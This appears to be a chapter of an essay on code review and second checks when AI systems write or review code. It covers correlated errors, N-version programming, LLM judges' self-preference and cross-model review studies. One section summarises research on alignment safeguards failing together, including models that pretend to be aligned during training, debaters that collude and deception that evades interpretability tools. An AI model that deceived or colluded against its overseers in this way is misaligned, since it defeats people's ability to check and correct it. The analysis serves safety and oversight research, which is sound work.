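These numbers don't measure what share of defects reviewers catch, since a reviewer may find no defects because the change has none. Bacchelli and Bird also sampled only discussions with at least two comments, so they would have missed any defect that an author fixed without replying. But their interviews are consistent with the counts. Reviewers said that understanding the change was the hardest part, and programmers rated finding defects as the task that needs the most understanding. A reviewer can notice a badly named variable without knowing why the change was made.

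Reviewers do better when they know the code. In the survey, 91 percent of respondents said they needed longer to review files they didn't know, and 82 percent said reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, which they mostly described as deeper and more likely to catch subtle defects. Bacchelli and Bird therefore advise teams to include reviewers who know the code, and warn against relying on review alone to assure quality.

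### Which benefits carry over to an AI author

If engineers value review even when reviewers find few bugs, they must get something else from it. Google has emphasized understandable code from the beginning. One of its first employees told Sadowski and colleagues that this was the main reason for introducing review, and also wanted more than one person to know each part of the code in case someone left. Programmers at Microsoft mentioned learning from each other, keeping the team informed and finding better solutions as benefits.

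Only some of this carries over when the author is an AI system, and teaching carries over least. At Google, developers in their first year typically received more than twice as many comments per change as those who had been there longer, and Sadowski and colleagues suggest that reviewers have fewer questions once an author knows the codebase. Fagan saw programmers improve within a single project because they learned within days which errors they tended to make. A deployed model will usually repeat a mistake unless someone adds the lesson to its notes or instructions, or retrains it. Once someone adds it, though, every copy of the agent can use it immediately, which is faster than a human team can learn.

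Review also affects engineers before anyone reads their code. One Microsoft manager thought that having to explain code to colleagues raised the standard of coding, and that this mattered even more than the outcome of the review. An engineer who expects a respected colleague to read her work has a reason to tidy it first. Whether the prospect of review makes a model's work more careful depends on how its developers trained it.

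The shared understanding that comes from review may be worth more when the author is an AI agent. A human author has understood the change at some point, but when an agent writes it, there may be no person who understands it until a reviewer reads it. This is a good reason for people to read AI-written code, but it would apply even if the agent never made mistakes, so it does not support the claim that capable agents need checking because they make them. That claim depends on how many mistakes a reviewer would catch.

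### How many flaws reviewers catch

Researchers can measure a detection rate properly only if they know which flaws are in the code. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security flaws. No developer found all seven, and on average they found between two and three. More experienced reviewers did not reliably do better. Reviewers who reported more real flaws also reported more false ones.

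This rate of about a third is far below Aetna's 82 percent, but the two tasks differed greatly. Aetna's inspectors worked as a team that included the program's own authors and looked for errors of every kind. The hired developers each worked alone on unfamiliar code, and security flaws often become apparent only when someone imagines malicious input. A colleague who reviews a change to a system she knows is probably between the two.

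Reviewers also seem to catch less when they have more to read. Sadowski and colleagues cite studies in which the number of useful comments fell as changes got larger. At Google, the average number of comments rose with the size of the change to a peak of 12.5 for changes of about 1,250 lines, or one comment per hundred lines. Google strongly encourages its developers to keep changes small.

Speed matters for a similar reason. Jason Cohen's 2006 book *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* drew on 2,500 reviews at the network company Cisco, where faster reviewers found fewer defects per thousand lines. Cohen advised reviewers to read no more than about 400 lines at a time and to stay well below 500 lines an hour. His company sold review software, and some reviewers may have read quickly because the code was simple and had few defects. But his advice is consistent with Fagan's limits. At Fagan's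 pace of 150 lines an hour, reviewing Google's median change would take ten minutes. A thousand-line change, which AI coding tools can produce very quickly, would take almost seven hours, and Fagan would have spread that over two days.

A company may care more about whether reviewed software has fewer defects in use than about detection rates. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation on Software Quality*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) studied how review related to defects after release in three large open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. They estimated that a component whose changes often went unreviewed could have up to two additional defects, and one whose changes were reviewed with little discussion could have up to five. A reviewer who only clicks "approve" would increase the share of changes reviewed without adding to the discussion.

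The link may not be causal, however. Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do code review measures explain the incidence of post-release defects?*, reanalysed the Qt data and added data from Google Chrome. The apparent effect of review depended heavily on which other variables were in the model, and models that left review out predicted defects at least as well. A component's size and its earlier defects were better predictors. Teams may review their riskiest components most carefully, which would hide a real benefit, so these results do not show that review is useless. But they do mean that nobody has yet measured with confidence how many defects review keeps out of released software.

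### Heartbleed and the PHP flaws

Two cases show how serious flaws get past people. At the end of 2011 Robin Seggelmann, a doctoral student in Germany, contributed a "heartbeat" feature to OpenSSL, a free software library that encrypts much of the traffic on the web. One computer sends another a short message and gets the same message back, which shows that the connection still works. The sender also states how long the message is, and Seggelmann's code did not check that number against the message's real length. Anyone who overstated the length could receive up to 64 kilobytes of other data from the other computer's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

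Stephen Henson, one of OpenSSL's main developers, reviewed the change and accepted it. OpenSSL released it in March 2012. The flaw, now known as Heartbleed, became public only in April 2014, after researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently.

Both men had the ability to prevent it. Seggelmann had even co-written the heartbeat feature's specification, which requires a computer to discard a message whose stated length is too large. But the error was a missing check, and a line that nobody wrote does not appear in the diff, so a reviewer has to think of it himself to notice that it is missing. Most of the logic errors that Fagan's inspectors found at Aetna were omissions too. To help them find such errors, their checklist had a section on missing logic, and one of its questions was whether the program explicitly tested its input values. The same question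 might have led Henson to the missing check.

The PHP flaws lasted much longer. PHP is the programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites. In October 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that an attacker could use to run code on a server without logging in. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that the flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade.

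AI models helped find both flaws. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports that the security firm Calif found the first in August with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI had paid for. Google's security team Wiz found the flaws independently some weeks later, using models from Google and OpenAI. Generations of programmers had been free to read this code, so the case is a strong example of AI usefully checking human work.

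In *Check Your PHP Version*, David (2026) relays the PHP Foundation's account that a developer had already noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024, and that the repair then stalled for months. Whittaker writes that researchers found worrying bugs that year but left them alone because nobody could exploit them. In 2026, Calif's researchers used AI to develop attacks that worked. Reviewers can therefore see a flaw and still misjudge how serious it is. A working attack makes that mistake much less likely, and the models made working attacks easier to produce.

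The models had human help with this. Calif said it had used generally available models, that its knowledge of PHP's history had mattered more than the choice of model, and that no model could yet find "all bugs" from simple prompts. Calif's *MAD Bugs* describes a separate audit in which the firm gave Claude about 20 old security advisories on one part of PHP, had it sort them by kind of bug, and then had it search a current version for more. Claude found a flaw that was 21 years old. Fagan's inspectors had prepared in much the same way, using a ranked list of errors found in earlier inspections.

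These discoveries show what AI checkers can find, but we can't calculate a detection rate from them because nobody knows how many flaws the same audits missed. In November, Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that another flaw had reopened a similar route into PHP. Neither the AI audits nor the people who made the emergency repairs had closed it.

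### Second checks in medicine

Medical researchers have evaluated second checks by patient outcomes. Operating teams using the World Health Organization's surgical checklist stop three times, before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room, to confirm points such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) compared 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 afterwards, in eight hospitals around the world. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the rate of major complications fell from 11 to 7 percent.

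A much larger study found almost no improvement. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) examined more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. Deaths went from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, a difference that could easily be chance, and complications barely changed. The eight hospitals in the first study had volunteered and received help with the checklist, whereas Ontario's were under pressure from a provincial policy, and some teams may have ticked the boxes without having the discussion the checklist was meant to prompt. Neither study assigned checklists to hospitals at random, so other changes may have affected both results.

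Many hospitals also require two nurses to check certain medicines, which is closer to code review because the second nurse examines the work of the first. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to children. Where the rules required a second check, doses that had one were no less likely to contain an error. In nearly all of these checks, the first nurse had shared information that could influence the second, such as the result of a calculation. Only about 1 percent were independent, so the study could not show whether independent checks would have worked better. When nurses made a second check that no rule required, errors were fewer and less serious.

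## How much a second check removes, and why errors must be independent

Two checks may be little better than one when the second nurse already knows the first nurse's answer. The reason is partly arithmetic, and it also applies to engineers reviewing code and AI models reviewing each other.

### What similar reviewers leave behind

Suppose a share p of an author's outputs is flawed, and a check finds a share d of the flaws, which the author then repairs. The share of outputs still flawed is

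p × (1 − d)

If 10 percent of outputs are flawed and a reviewer finds 60 percent of the flaws, 4 percent of outputs remain flawed. A second reviewer who finds 60 percent of the remaining flaws reduces this to 1.6 percent, and five such reviewers in total reduce it to about 0.1 percent. If the reviewers' errors were independent, a company could therefore reach any level of reliability by hiring enough mediocre reviewers.

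The second reviewer can catch only the flaws that the first one missed, and those tend to be harder to find. Suppose 10 percent of outputs are flawed. Half of the flaws are easy, and each reviewer finds 95 percent of them. The other half are hard, and each reviewer finds 25 percent of them. The first check then finds 60 percent of all flaws and leaves 4 percent of outputs flawed, just as it would if every flaw had a 60 percent chance of being found. But the second check finds less than 60 percent of the remaining flaws, because most of them are hard.

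| Number of checks | Still flawed, if all flaws are equally hard to find | Still flawed, if half are easy and half are hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.3% |

Out of 1,000 outputs, 100 have a flaw, 50 easy to catch and 50 hard. The first reviewer leaves two or three easy flaws and about 37 hard ones. Nearly all the remaining flaws are hard, so each later reviewer removes only about a quarter of them. Five reviewers leave almost twelve times as many flaws as the simple calculation predicts. If a tenth of the flaws were invisible to every reviewer of this kind, 1 percent of the outputs would stay flawed however many reviewers the company hired.

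For two reviewers of the same kind, the general result is

share still flawed = p × [(1 − d)² + variance of d]

Here d is the average detection rate, and the variance measures how much that rate differs from one flaw to another. In the example, the first term is 0.16 and the variance is 0.35², or about 0.12. Their sum, about 0.28, gives the 2.8 percent in the table. The simple calculation is correct only when the variance is zero.

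If the two reviewers differ, the covariance of their detection rates replaces the variance, and a covariance can be negative. For example, a second reviewer with the opposite strengths might find 25 percent of the flaws that are easy for the first and 95 percent of those that are hard. This pair leaves 0.4 percent of outputs flawed, compared with 1.6 percent for independent reviewers, so opposite strengths can be better than independence. A reviewer with a poor overall detection rate can be more useful than a second good one if she catches what the good one misses.

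A good enough reviewer can also make up for the lack of a second, independent one. A reviewer who finds 90 percent of all flaws leaves 10 percent of them, while two independent reviewers who each find 60 percent leave 16 percent. More capable reviewers therefore help even when they all miss the same flaws, though adding a second copy of the same reviewer then catches no additional flaws.

### Three agents and a vote

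Several agents can each do the same task and then choose among the results, instead of reviewing one piece of work. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a scheme of this kind in 2016 and called it reliability amplification. He was interested in building a strong system out of many calls to a weaker one, and saw that errors would accumulate across those calls, as they do over the steps of a long task.

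His remedy first draws three agents from the same source, each with a small chance ε of being bad. The agents talk, and each proposes an action. Each then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the scheme picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

If each of the three agents independently has a 1 percent chance, ε, of being bad, two or more are bad only about three times in 10,000, in which case the scheme probably fails. Exactly one is bad about 3 percent of the time. A random choice among the proposals would pick the bad one in a third of those cases, so the failure rate would be about 1 percent, the same as for a single agent. If the two good agents always recognise each other's proposals, only the cases with two or more bad agents remain, and the failure rate falls from ε to about 3ε², or 0.03 percent. Christiano regarded a fall to the order of ε² as the best case.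 If the discussion only halves the bad proposal's chance of winning, the failure rate falls to about 0.5 percent.

The scheme works only if the good agents can agree on one answer when many would be acceptable. Christiano imagined a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each agent picks at random. If the agents with good answers cannot agree on one, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the rest, and the failure rate stays at 1 percent.

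Checkers must also have roughly equal abilities. In a group of two people and one hostile superintelligence, the superintelligence would probably have far more influence on the outcome than either person, and could steer them towards failures too subtle for them to foresee.

Finally, the input must not determine whether an agent fails. Christiano's scheme assumes that an agent is either good on every question or bad, and he treated failure on particular questions as a separate problem. When most agents fail on a question, a vote makes failure more likely. If an agent gets a question wrong 75 percent of the time, the majority of three such agents gets it wrong 84 percent of the time. Agent A from the earlier comparison always fails the same 40 tasks out of 100, so it gains nothing from a vote among copies of itself. Agent B fails at random, so a vote among three copies raises its success rate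 from 60 to 65 percent.

Three experienced engineers come fairly close to meeting all of these conditions. They can usually agree on one of several acceptable designs, and none is clever enough to dominate the others. They also learned their trade in different places, so one may notice a mistake that another would make. Three copies of one model meet the first two conditions at least as well, since their abilities are identical. But they do badly on the last because they have the same training and weights. If one copy gets a question wrong, the others are likely to get it wrong too, unless random variation between runs leads one of them to the right answer.

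### Programmers who made the same mistakes

Engineers tested a similar assumption about people in the 1980s. In "N-version programming", several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions side by side, and the majority decides the output. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of this assumption.

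Knight and Leveson had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine write the same program, which read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

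Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave the right result more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 tests, a tenth as many. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but can give the wrong answer on a computer with limited precision. Several, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, allowed for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. Having different teachers did not prevent shared faults, since all those that Knight and Leveson analysed involved programs from both universities. Experience didn't either, since the most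 experienced real-time programmer in the group wrote a program with several of the common faults.

Knight and Leveson offered two explanations that fit the arithmetic of easy and hard flaws. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and the students named much the same parts as difficult. Compilers and tests may also catch the unusual mistakes and miss the common ones. Every program had already passed 200 tests, so the remaining faults were ones that such tests tend to miss.

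Knight and Leveson had tested one small program, written by students, and they concluded that the reliability of N-version programming may be lower than the theory predicts, not that the method never works. Some proponents of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that these critics had misdescribed it.

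Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that where software must be extremely reliable, no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently. If two programs each fail once in a million runs and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in a trillion runs, and nobody can run enough tests to check that.

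### The same program, written by coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI agents. The result bears directly on another paper by Monperrus, *The End of Code Review*, which proposes replacing human reviewers with an independent agent. The team combined 23 models from several developers with five agent products and three programming languages. Of the resulting 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

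More than half of the 48 programs never failed in a million further tests. Two or more of the others failed together on 429 tests, when about 115 would be expected if their errors were independent. The ratio of actual to expected joint failures is lower than for the students' programs, but that does not mean the agents were more diverse. One very bad program raised the number expected by chance, and within each programming language the ratio was between 17 and 155.

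Most of the errors came from one geometry problem. The program has to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but many agents computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several developers' models. Among pairs of programs from different agent products where both failed at least once, more than half of the pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

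Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three from the 48 programs and let the majority decide. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and the maximum fell from 10,469 to 419. But 32 percent of the groups still failed, and they averaged about 416 failures each, very close to the maximum. Voting had removed nearly all the unusual errors but barely reduced the common one.

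### Models that choose the same wrong answer

One program is a narrow basis for judging language models in general. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares hundreds of models using their published answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, it measures how often they chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent if each model had picked a wrong answer at random. On another with 349 models, they did so 42 percent of the time, against 13 percent by chance.

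Models agreed more in their errors when they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Some of these shared errors come from the test rather than the models. Examiners write wrong answers to be tempting, so people who get a question wrong also tend to choose the same wrong answer. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as sharing an error, and this happens most often to accurate models. The measure also leaves out how often two models fail on the same question. Still, a reviewer that would have chosen the same wrong answer as the author is less likely to object to it.

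Voting among models helps less when they make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a legal benchmark, reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best model's 90.5 percent. Part of the loss must come from giving weaker models an equal vote, but the models' errors would have cancelled out much more often if they had been scattered across different options.

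Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at what similar errors do to a model that acts as a judge. To measure similarity they had to remove a statistical illusion. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions, even if their errors are unrelated. So they started from an existing measure with the form

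similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the two models agree on 91 percent of the questions, they score 0.5, halfway between unrelated and identical. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probability each model assigns to each option.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others, without an answer key. The nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for the accuracy of the model being marked. For example, one large model in Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model, made by Meta, was more accurate.

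Researchers call a judge's bias towards its own work self-preference. Much of it can be explained by the judge's own mistakes, without the vanity of Weinberg's programmer, who cannot find fault with what he regards as part of himself. Kim and colleagues point out that a judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer. In their data, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly related ones. It underrated more accurate models because it gave them no credit on questions it got wrong.

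Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models at different levels of ability, leaving out pairs from the same developer. More capable models made more similar mistakes. If this continues, each AI reviewer will find more flaws as models improve, but a second reviewer will add less to what the first one finds. The finding comes from multiple-choice tests of openly available models from 2024 and earlier, so it needs repeating on current models and longer tasks.

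### Models reviewing their own code

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, measured how self-review affects working code. They had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each write programs for 116 competition problems of medium or high difficulty. Each model then reviewed its own programs and the other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run anything, and had to submit either the original or a corrected version. Hidden tests determined which programs worked.

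| Author | Reviewer | Flawed before review | Repaired | Working programs broken | Flawed after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 10 | 3 | 13 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 33 | 21 | 6 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 33 | 26 | 5 | 12 |

Self-review helped GPT-5.5 repair 21 of its own 33 failures, which suggests that many of them were slips that a second attempt would avoid. Claude gained nothing from reviewing itself. Xiang and colleagues think it may already have checked its work more thoroughly while writing, since it took more than twice as long over each draft, and it mostly missed the same errors again on review.

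The experiment also shows that a check can do harm, which the simple arithmetic ignored. If the reviewer breaks a share b of the good outputs, then

share flawed after review = p × (1 − d) + (1 − p) × b

Review helps only if it fixes more errors than it introduces, which means p × d must be greater than (1 − p) × b. As the author improves, p shrinks and a careless reviewer can contribute less. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it broke 13 that worked, so even if it had repaired all ten flawed ones, the result would have been worse than no review.

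However, the reviewers in this experiment had more power than a colleague who comments on a pull request. They replaced the author's program with their own version, and nobody could reject a bad change. In one case GPT-5.5 replaced a working method with one that failed. The author of a pull request can answer a mistaken comment, and a test suite would have stopped some of the broken versions. Xiang and colleagues suggest making the reviewer first decide whether to intervene.

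The comparison included only two models, and Claude was the stronger one. Claude repaired five more of GPT-5.5's failures than GPT-5.5 did, which may have been because it was a different model or simply because it was better at these problems.

### Whether a different checker helps

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closer to separating these explanations. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 short programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Other sessions of Claude, and models from Google and OpenAI, then looked for the 150 errors.

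In the main comparison, two separate reviews by Claude found 64 of the errors between them, or 43 percent. One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 85, or 57 percent. The two models' misses were still not independent. Claude's review found 56 of the errors and GPT-5.4's found 64, so independent reviews would be expected to find about 96 between them.

On the 29 items where this comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be chance. So some of the mixed pair's advantage over two Claude reviews may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. A small, cheap model from Google scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work.

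Song describes other weaknesses in the data. Claude found between 29 and 56 errors per round, and the main comparison used its best round. A program decided which errors each review had found, partly by matching Korean keywords. Many of Claude's reviews were in English, so the program may have missed some of the errors Claude found, which would probably exaggerate what the second model adds.

The breakdown by type of error supports the arithmetic's division of flaws into easy and hard. Four of the review set-ups found 35 to 58 percent of the factual errors but only 14 to 21 percent of the missing functions. The Heartbleed error that OpenSSL's reviewer missed was also an omission. If every model is bad at noticing omissions, combining models from different developers will not fix that.

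A different model also raises different false alarms. Song attributed about 9 percent of the false objections from outside models to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. Most of these were claims that a real tool or feature did not exist.

Giving the same model different information is cheaper than buying a second model, but there is less evidence that it works. In Song's experiment, a fresh session that saw only the finished work scored barely higher than a review in the conversation that had produced it, and the difference was not significant. A second review in that same conversation scored worst of all the methods. Hiding the original request from reviewers made little consistent difference. A nurse who recalculates a dose without seeing the first answer avoids an obvious source of influence. A model in a fresh session can't see the earlier conversation either, but it has the same weights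 and so may make the same mistakes.

Tests run the program, so a mistake can't pass them just by looking plausible. Randomly drawn tests are also independent of each other, so running more of them keeps removing flaws long after adding more readers of the same kind would have stopped helping. In the launch program, the mistake about the circle got through so often because a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has only an 8 percent chance of failing at least one of 200 random tests. With 10,000 tests, the chance rises above 98 percent.

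This works only if someone knows the right answers. Knight and Leveson had a reference program to supply them, but most software projects do not. Some engineers at the time proposed treating an output as correct whenever two versions agreed, but that relies on the versions not sharing faults. Similarly, a model that writes both the code and the tests can put the same misunderstanding into both. Tests also cannot resolve an unclear specification. Ron and colleagues found that some programs had "failed" because the specification did not say how to compare certain angles.

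Disagreement is more informative than agreement. In the Airbus A310, two programs helped control the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. On Swedish railways near Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. Neither system had to decide which program was right. Comparing two models' answers in this way would catch every case where only one is wrong and some where both are. In Kim and colleagues' data on 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave different answers 40 percent of the time. But the method needs a safe way to stop, or a person who has time to look into each disagreement.

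Using human reviewers is the remaining way to make the errors differ, but none of these experiments measured how often people miss the same flaws as a model. Models helped find the PHP flaws that people had left in place, and Epoch's staff caught the error in GPT-6 Astra's experiment, so people and models probably have partly different blind spots. These cases do not show how different those blind spots are. People also share blind spots with each other, as Knight and Leveson's students did.

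### When the methods for making AI safe share their failures

The same reasoning that applies to checks for mistakes applies to protection against wrong aims, where developers also hope to combine several imperfect safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) begins with an example of ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten safeguards fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same circumstances, they fail together 10 percent of the time, and nine of them add no protection. Intermediate cases can be nearly as bad. If there is a 1 percent chance of some condition that defeats all ten, the risk is at least 1 percent, however well each one works otherwise.

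Dung and Mai took seven techniques for giving AI systems the right aims and asked which of seven possible conditions would make each one fail. One condition is that systems learn early in training to pretend to have the right aims. Another is that judging work is hardly easier than producing it.

The cheapest techniques turned out to share almost all their weaknesses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. A variant uses ratings from another model, and in "weak-to-strong" training a less capable supervisor teaches a more capable system. All three need a person or model that can recognise good behaviour, and all three could fail if the system being trained starts pretending to behave well early on. Using them together therefore protects much less than using three independent techniques would.

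Other combinations look better in theory. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. This might expose a system that is pretending, but the two could collude. Representation engineering involves finding and adjusting patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. It does not depend on judging outputs or on a second system that might collude, but a system that learned to deceive early might also learn to evade it. Dung and Mai recommend research on combining debate with representation engineering because each covers most of the other's weaknesses.

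The analysis rests on argument, and its authors call it exploratory. Nobody has measured how often these techniques fail, either separately or together, and some of the classifications are debatable. For iterated amplification, in which a person breaks a task into parts for weaker systems to solve, deception and collusion are described as possible dangers in the discussion, but the technique is marked as safe from both in the summary table. The recommended pair, debate and representation engineering, also share a weakness. Like all but one of the seven techniques, they rely on the assumption that what a system learns in training carries over safely to new situations.

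## How a reviewer can check work it could not have produced

Code reviewers are normally the author's peers. The colleague who asks about the repeated hour in the calendar could have written the change himself, and much of his skill as a reviewer comes from having written similar ones. An AI author may be able to do things its reviewer cannot. The reviewer can then contribute only if judging work takes less ability than producing it, which Dung and Mai listed among the assumptions that might fail.

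### Finding one fault and producing a correct whole

Computer scientists study the difference between finding an answer and checking one with a puzzle called satisfiability. The puzzle has a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three has to be in its named position. Forty switches have about a trillion possible settings, and someone looking for one that satisfies every rule may have to try many of them. Someone checking a proposed setting only has to go down the list of rules. If the setting breaks a rule, she knows it is wrong, even if she has no idea how to find a setting that works.

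Reviewing a program can be similar. The programmer who wrote the calendar change had to get every date right, but her reviewer can show that she didn't with one meeting at half past two on an autumn morning. Trębacz and colleagues, who rely on this difference for OpenAI's code reviewer, argue that writing a correct change often takes a broad search, while showing that a change is wrong usually takes a few well-aimed guesses and tests.

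In one case from mathematics, a weaker model helped to confirm a proof that a stronger one had found. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. Finding the proof took about 10,000 agents 88 hours. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the model behind those agents was more capable than GPT-6 Astra. According to the same article, translating the proof into a form that a computer can check, and then checking it, took 17 hours with GPT-6 Astra. This comparison of times is rough, because elapsed hours are a poor measure of computing effort.

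Checking code is not always easier than writing it, however. Suppose a program has 40 on/off settings and fails in exactly one combination of them. A reviewer who can test a million combinations a second may need almost 13 days to find the failure. With 60 settings, she may need about 37,000 years. This is the same kind of search as solving the switch puzzle, though the author may have introduced the fault by accident in a few seconds. Reading the code could be much quicker than testing it, but only if the code is clear enough for the odd case to stand out.

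Nobody has proved that even the puzzle is harder to solve than to check. The P versus NP question, whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve, remains open. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve the hardest such puzzles must grow exponentially with the number of switches. The result does not help reviewers in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and rules, far more than any computer could store.

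A reviewer's objections also deserve more trust than her approvals. If she names a case in which the program fails, anyone can check by running the program on that case. If she reports that she found nothing, the program may be correct, or she may have looked in the wrong places. A weak reviewer can therefore make valuable objections even when her approval means little.

Even expert reviewers have struggled to check some AI work. The First Proof experiment gave AI systems research problems in mathematics and left the discussion of their solutions to an online message board. The organisers found some of the solutions "nearly impossible to vet", according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. The experiment had no funding or formal grading, so part of the difficulty may have been a lack of time. For the second round, the organisers ran the tests themselves and had human referees check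 every answer.

### From CriticGPT to OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI's research on AI reviewers goes back to CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise answers that contained code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). People who cannot tell whether code is correct may also be unable to tell whether a criticism of it is correct, so the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written code and describe each one. Contractors who later rated the criticisms could see these descriptions, so they knew what a good reviewer should have found. To keep the bugs difficult to find, the contractors who inserted them were also supposed to confirm that an existing AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

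Human reviewers from the same pool of contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did. When the errors were a model's own rather than inserted, raters preferred a model's criticism to a person's 63 percent of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' weaker results mainly to their short reviews and gaps in knowledge, for instance of particular Python libraries, and they think some people could have done better than the models.

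The critics also invented bugs more often than people did. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them, they caught about as many bugs as the models did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. They deleted comments more often than they added them, so they mostly helped by rejecting bad objections. That is easier than raising good ones if testing an objection takes less skill than thinking of it.

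CriticGPT reviewed single answers to single questions, but the reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues described in December 2025 judges changes to large codebases, where a line that looks harmless may break something in another file. Most earlier AI reviewers saw only the diff and perhaps a few lines around it. With that limited context, GPT-5 found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. When the team let it search the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for review improved it further.

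The team deliberately accepted a lower detection rate in return for higher precision, since developers will ignore or switch off a reviewer that wastes their time. Their formula for the value of a comment, given earlier, shows how sure the reviewer needs to be. If S is the cost saved, V the cost of verifying the comment and F the cost of a false alarm, a comment is worth making when

P(correct) > (V + F) ÷ (S + F)

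In the earlier example, verifying a comment takes one hour and a false alarm wastes another two. The reviewer should then mention a bug that would waste ten hours if it is more than 25 percent likely to be right. For a bug that would waste four hours, the threshold is 50 percent, and a bug that would waste only one is not worth mentioning even when the reviewer is certain. An hour is a realistic figure for verification. In the talk about the system, Trębacz and colleagues report that Trębacz several times thought a comment on her own code was wrong, then found after an hour of digging that the model was right. Even the experienced engineers OpenAI hired to evaluate the comments found it hard to judge them on code they hadn't written.

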